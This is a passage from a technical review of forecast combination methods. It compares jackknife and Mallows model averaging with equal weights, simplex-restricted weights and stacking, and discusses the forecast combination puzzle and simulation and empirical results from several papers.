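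The coverage proof for time series usually requires the weights to converge to fixed values. JMA and MMA weights do so at the rate 1/√n if one weight vector is better than all others in the population. If a correct candidate is nested in an over-fitted one, however, both make the same predictions in the limit, so any division of weight between them is equally good and the weights stay random. The proof does not apply to this case, which Qu, Wang and Zhang leave to future work, but their simulations do not show that coverage fails there.

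The gap looks possible to close. Squared error is strictly convex, so any two optimal weight vectors must give the same combined prediction, since otherwise their midpoint would have a lower error than both. The forecast can therefore converge even if the weights do not. The paper's theorem already has an alternative condition that requires only stable fitted values, and linear regressions with random weights would probably satisfy it.

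### Confidence sets for the weights

Forecasters may also want to know how precisely the data determine the weights. Ordinary standard errors do not work, because the best weights often lie on the edge of the unit simplex, where some are zero. *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight* (Canen and Song, 2025) tests each possible weight vector and keeps those that the test does not reject.

Canen and Song's test uses the rate at which the criterion changes as each weight rises. At the best weight vector, this rate must be the same for all candidates with positive weight and at least as high for the others, because otherwise moving some weight would lower the criterion. The test statistic measures how far the estimated rates are from this pattern, relative to their sampling error. The test compares this statistic with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the data,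 so it needs no simulation.

They tested the method on averages of three, five or seven groups, with 100 to 1,000 people per group. The 95% confidence set contained the true weights in 94.5% to 96.1% of samples when all the weights were positive, and in 95.3% to 99.7% when some were zero. With three groups of 100 people and positive weights, the interval for a single weight had an average length of 0.17. With seven groups it was 0.37, which is wide for a weight of 0.2.

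The same set gives intervals for quantities that depend on the weights. Canen and Song compute a 99.5% confidence set for the weights, then a 95.5% interval for the quantity at each weight vector in the set, and combine the intervals. The result has at least 95% coverage in large samples. For a combined forecast, this would give an interval for the best average's prediction of the mean, not for the outcome.

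The theory allows several equally good weight vectors, and the set then covers each of them with at least the intended probability. But it also requires that the sampling variance of the estimated rates of change, after the usual scaling by √n, does not go to zero. This condition seems to fail if a correct candidate is nested in an over-fitted one. The difference between their estimated rates is then a product of two estimation errors, each of order 1/√n, so it shrinks like 1/n and its scaled variance goes to zero. The simulations do not test this case, because their designs have a single best weight vector.

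## Estimated weights against equal weights

In many forecasting studies, equal weights match or beat weights estimated from the data. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after comparing ways of combining forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the best methods in that study often adapted little or not at all to the data. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes the same pattern in many empirical studies and simulations. An exception is Cheng and Hansen's US macroeconomic data, where JMA had a lower median error than equal weights at every horizon.

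### The cost of estimating a weight

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2 and an error covariance of 0.8. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, which gives an MSFE of 0.933. Equal weights give 0.950, so knowing the best weight would reduce the MSFE by less than 2%.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors. If the errors are normal and independent over time, and the weights only have to sum to one, estimating the weight from T periods adds 0.933/(T − 2) to the MSFE on average. With 20 periods, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.29, and in more than half of samples it is further from two thirds than one half is. The average MSFE is 0.985, clearly worse than with equal weights. With 100 periods it is 0.943, slightly better than with equal weights. The two methods have the same average MSFE at 58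 periods, or more than 14 years of quarterly data.

Under the same assumptions, estimating weights for M forecasts over T periods raises the MSFE by a fraction (M − 1)/(T − M), which grows with M and is 10% for ten forecasts and 100 periods. *Forecast combinations* credits this explanation to Smith and Wallis, who showed in 2009 that equal weights should outperform estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal. In 2011 Elliott calculated how much the best weights could improve on equal weights, and found that the gain is often too small to offset the estimation error.

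Such small differences are also hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that errors in the estimated weights have no first-order effect on the usual tests of forecast accuracy. When two combinations use the same candidates, the variability of the candidates can easily hide even large differences due to the weights. In the example, a forecaster who knew the best weight would need about 900 forecasts for the advantage over equal weights to reach twice its standard error. Many reports of a tie between estimated and equal weights are therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good.

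### When equal weights fail

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that estimation error explains only part of the puzzle. In many studies, researchers or professional forecasters have already removed the weak candidates, so the best weights for the rest are close to equal. Structural breaks can make old data a poor basis for estimating current weights. Publication bias may also contribute, because researchers have little reason to emphasise equal weights when they do badly.

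Qian and colleagues also distinguish two goals of combining forecasts. Improvement means beating every candidate, and adaptation means matching the best one without knowing which it is. They cite Yang's 2004 results on the smallest extra risk that any method can guarantee. With K forecasts and T periods, this extra risk is of order K ln(1 + T/K)/T for improvement if T exceeds K², and ln(K)/T for adaptation. For 10 forecasts and 200 periods, these are 0.152 and 0.012, so the extra risk is about 13 times as large for improvement, up to constants. A method designed for improvement can therefore lose to equal weights because there was little to improve.

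But equal weights are not robust either. Qian and colleagues consider two candidates, the correct regression on x and the sample mean. If x explains half of the outcome's variance, the equal-weight average has a large-sample MSFE 25% higher than that of the correct regression.

Adding a redundant forecast can make an equal-weighted average less accurate. If we add an exact copy of the worse forecast to the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, equal weights put a third on the better forecast instead of a half. The MSFE rises from 0.950 to 1.000, the same as using the better forecast alone. JMA avoids this problem because the copy adds no new combination to choose from.

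Qian and colleagues propose treating the equal-weight average as a candidate and weighting it against other combinations with AFTER, Yang's method for adaptation. Adding the average to JMA's candidates would change nothing, since the unit simplex already contains equal weights. The forecaster would need a separate step that chooses between the finished JMA combination and the equal-weight average.

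### What cross-validated weights can and cannot fix

JMA handles part of the problem of estimating weights. Granger and Ramanathan's regression needs a record of past forecasts, which is often short. JMA uses a held-out error for every observation, so it has more data for estimating the weights, and these errors reflect overfitting.

Restricting the weights to the simplex, so that they are non-negative and sum to one, limits the remaining loss of accuracy. In the example with 20 periods, keeping the weight between 0 and 1 reduces the MSFE from 0.985 to about 0.973. The restriction also ensures that the combined forecast never has a larger error than the worst candidate. The weights still contain estimation error, however, and equal weights give a lower MSFE of 0.950.

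The same is true of the earlier example with two nested regressions that differ by one predictor. The table compares the MMA losses from that example, in units of σ²/n, with the losses under equal weights and under the best fixed weights. The MMA figures are also about right for JMA in large samples with equal variances.

| True effect, in standard errors | Best fixed weights | Equal weights | MMA |
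|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 4.25 | 1.24 |

Equal weights beat MMA until the true effect is somewhat more than two standard errors, and at one standard error they are exactly the best weights. Their advantage, which arises when the candidates are about equally good, never exceeds about 0.4σ²/n, but their disadvantage grows without limit as the effect gets larger.

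Asymptotic optimality does not apply to the first three rows. A larger sample moves a given predictor down the table, but when a predictor's effect is about one standard error in the current sample, MMA's loss is 1.7 times the lowest possible loss, whatever the sample size. The optimality theorems assume conditions under which this excess loss is negligible.

### Hansen's comparison of eleven methods

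Hansen (2008) compared MMA with ten other methods. In the first design, the outcome depends on 12 predictors, each a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5. The 13 nested candidates contain an intercept and the first 0 to 12 predictors. Hansen used 200 observations and eight patterns of coefficients, two of which do not decline steadily along the list. He varied the share of variance that the predictors explain from 10% to 90%. In the second design, the outcome is a moving average of past shocks, and the candidates are autoregressions with 0 to 12 lags. He simulated 20,000 samples for each setting.

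No method was best in every setting, so Hansen compared their maximum regret. A method's regret in one setting is its MSFE minus the lowest MSFE among the eleven methods, and its maximum regret is the largest of these values across all settings. The unit is again σ²/n, so a regret of 200 means an additional error as large as the unavoidable σ².

| Method | Predictors: maximum regret | Moving average: maximum regret |
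|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 146.0 | 100.0 |
| Median forecast | 145.0 | 3.3 |
| Bates–Granger | 70.0 | 3.0 |
| Granger–Ramanathan, unrestricted | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Granger–Ramanathan, unit simplex | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Weights based on BIC | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| Weights based on AIC | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| MMA | 2.6 | 1.0 |

In the first design, equal weights added at most 0.73σ² to the MSFE, and MMA added at most 0.013σ². Restricting the Granger–Ramanathan weights to the simplex cut their regret by about 90% in both designs. The median forecast shows that equal weights failed in the moving-average design because of a few very bad candidates, probably those with no lags or only one, which the median ignores. In the first design, many candidates can be bad at once, so the median does not help.

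These results are a reason for caution about equal weights, but the comparison is not typical. Maximum regret depends on the most extreme setting, and few economic forecasters have predictors that explain 90% of the variance. The simulations also suit MMA because the relationships are stable and the errors have equal variances. Only MMA, Bates–Granger weights and weights based on BIC were not dominated by another method.

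Equal weights and the median were not much better than Bates–Granger weights in any setting. Hansen argues that a simple average makes sense only for a reasonable list of candidates, so the method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them.

### Which restrictions to keep

The simplex requires weights to lie between 0 and 1 and to sum to one, and either or both of these rules could explain why it helps when samples are short. In October 2025 Zou and colleagues compared five sets of permitted weights, including the simplex, each rule alone, and no restriction. If the true mean is some weighted sum of the candidate forecasts, the simplex generally gives the largest bias and unrestricted weights the smallest.

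The paper's upper bound on the variance of the combined forecast is tighter when the weights are more restricted. On the simplex, the bound does not depend directly on the number of candidates. For weights between 0 and 1 it is proportional to that number, and for unrestricted weights there is no general bound. The bounds on the MSFE rank the same way, so the paper advises using more restrictions when the aim is to forecast. But a looser bound does not necessarily mean a larger error, and in the simulations the methods with looser bounds often have smaller errors.

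These simulations use 10,000 observations and 42 predictors. In some designs each candidate has its own four predictors, and in others neighbouring candidates share predictors. The table gives the MSFE on test data for weights estimated by regression in four of the 16 settings. The unavoidable error variance is 1.

| Predictors | Candidates | No restriction | Sum to one | Between 0 and 1 | Simplex |
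|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, uncorrelated | Separate | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 |
| Normal, correlated | Overlapping | 1.29 | 2.59 | 1.30 | 2.26 |
| Heavy-tailed, uncorrelated | Separate | 21.9 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 25.2 |
| Heavy-tailed, uncorrelated | Overlapping | 483 | 397 | 22.6 | 28.7 |

Dropping the sum-to-one rule while keeping each weight between 0 and 1 lowered the MSFE in all 16 settings. This is consistent with Ando and Li's argument for dropping the rule, which applies to candidates with different predictors, not nested ones.

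Allowing negative weights while keeping their sum at one helped in nine settings and hurt in seven. It helped most when the predictors were normal and uncorrelated. It hurt badly when the predictors were heavy-tailed and the candidates overlapped, because the forecasts are then very similar and the regression can give them large weights of opposite sign. Hansen (2008) likewise warns that minimizing the Mallows criterion without the non-negativity rule can lead to "terrible empirical performance".

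A few extreme observations probably determine the errors reported in the heavy-tailed rows, because those predictors follow a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. More importantly, with 10,000 observations, estimating even 40 weights increases the error by about 0.4%, so these simulations provide little evidence about short samples, where restrictions should help most. They also include neither equal weights nor cross-validated weights, which appear only in the paper's theory.

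Zou and colleagues suggest using the data to choose the restriction. The forecaster estimates the candidate models on a third of the sample and the weights on another third, then uses the last third to build prediction intervals and keeps the restriction that gives the shortest intervals. With 90 observations, this leaves only 30 for each step, so a forecaster with a short sample is probably better off choosing the restriction in advance.

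### Tests by authors of rival methods

Researchers who propose a new method have no reason to favour JMA, but they do have reason to choose designs that suit their own. Liu and Kuo (2016), in *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions*, compared JMA with a plug-in method. The plug-in method expresses the expected loss of an average in terms of its squared bias and variance, estimates the unknown quantities from the largest regression, and chooses the weights on the simplex that minimise the result. It reduces to MMA when the estimate of the squared-bias term is unbiased and the error variances are equal. Liu and Kuo also used a version with a biased estimate, which did better in most of their simulations.

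The main simulation has 200 observations, an intercept and four other predictors, with all 32 subsets of these as candidate models. With equal variances, JMA and MMA were indistinguishable. With unequal variances, JMA was better when the correlations between the predictors' shocks were 0.25 or 0.5. The biased plug-in method beat both in most settings. In a second simulation with seven nested candidates and 100 to 1,000 observations, most methods performed similarly, apart from weights based on BIC.

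Liu and Kuo then forecast quarterly US stock returns in excess of the Treasury bill rate, using ten predictors, such as the dividend yield and inflation, and 1,025 candidate models. The first forecast, for early 1965, uses data from 1947 to 1964, and each later forecast adds a quarter, up to the end of 2011. JMA had a lower cumulative squared error than MMA, and both consistently beat the historical average return. The plug-in methods did better still. The biased plug-in version reduced the squared error by 2.23% relative to the historical average (p = 0.025), but Liu and Kuo report no formal test comparing it with JMA.

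The same application also tests complete subset regression, a cleverer form of equal weighting. The forecaster chooses a number κ and takes the simple average of all regressions with exactly κ predictors. With κ = 4 or 5, this method had the lowest cumulative error, about the same as the plug-in method, so it evidently beat JMA. With any other κ, it did worse than the plug-in method.

This works because averaging shrinks the coefficients. With κ = 4, each of the ten predictors appears in 84 of the 210 regressions, so if the predictors were uncorrelated, averaging would multiply every full-regression coefficient by 0.4. Strong shrinkage suits stock returns, which are barely predictable. But Liu and Kuo found the best κ only after seeing the forecast errors, and a forecaster in 1965 would have had to guess it. JMA sets its shrinkage from past data, so the comparison somewhat favors equal weights.

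Vassend's paper of April 2026 tests stacking, a close relative of JMA, on small samples. This version of stacking uses five-fold cross-validation and the log score, whereas JMA uses leave-one-out squared error. Vassend's own method starts from prior weights that are lower for models whose in-sample fit overstates their predictive accuracy by more. It then chooses weights that fit the sample well without moving too far from the prior ones.

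In Vassend's simulation, the outcome depended on up to 20 predictors, and each of the ten candidate regressions used one to five predictors picked at random. Vassend ran 1,000 repetitions, with training samples of 10 to 200 observations. With very small samples, stacking did substantially worse than both the new method and weights that depend exponentially on each candidate's cross-validation score. With larger samples, stacking did about as well as the new method and better than the exponential weights. The new method's weights also varied less from sample to sample at every sample size.

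Vassend also averaged six machine-learning models on 12 real data sets. The table gives the log loss on test data for the four smallest sets and the largest. Lower is better.

| Data set | Observations | New method | Stacking | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Heart disease | 293 | 0.387 | 0.389 | 0.394 |
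| Heart failure | 299 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

Of the four smallest data sets, the table shows the exponential weights beating every form of stacking only on the two with fewer than 100 observations. Stacking was slightly better on the other two, although Vassend writes that the exponential weights won on all four. Stacking therefore does seem to perform worse in small samples, but only in very small ones, at least for these six models.

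Some of that weakness may come from using five folds. With ten observations, each regression is fitted to only eight, and the largest candidates have six coefficients. JMA leaves out one observation at a time, so it would fit each regression to nine, and its squared-error criterion penalizes a confident wrong forecast less than the log score does. It might therefore do better than stacking did here, though its weights would still have estimation error.

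Vassend's comparison does not include the equal-weight average. A version of the new method with equal prior weights made much worse predictions, but this is not evidence against shrinking JMA weights towards equality, because the new method, unlike JMA, relies on its prior weights to correct for overfitting.
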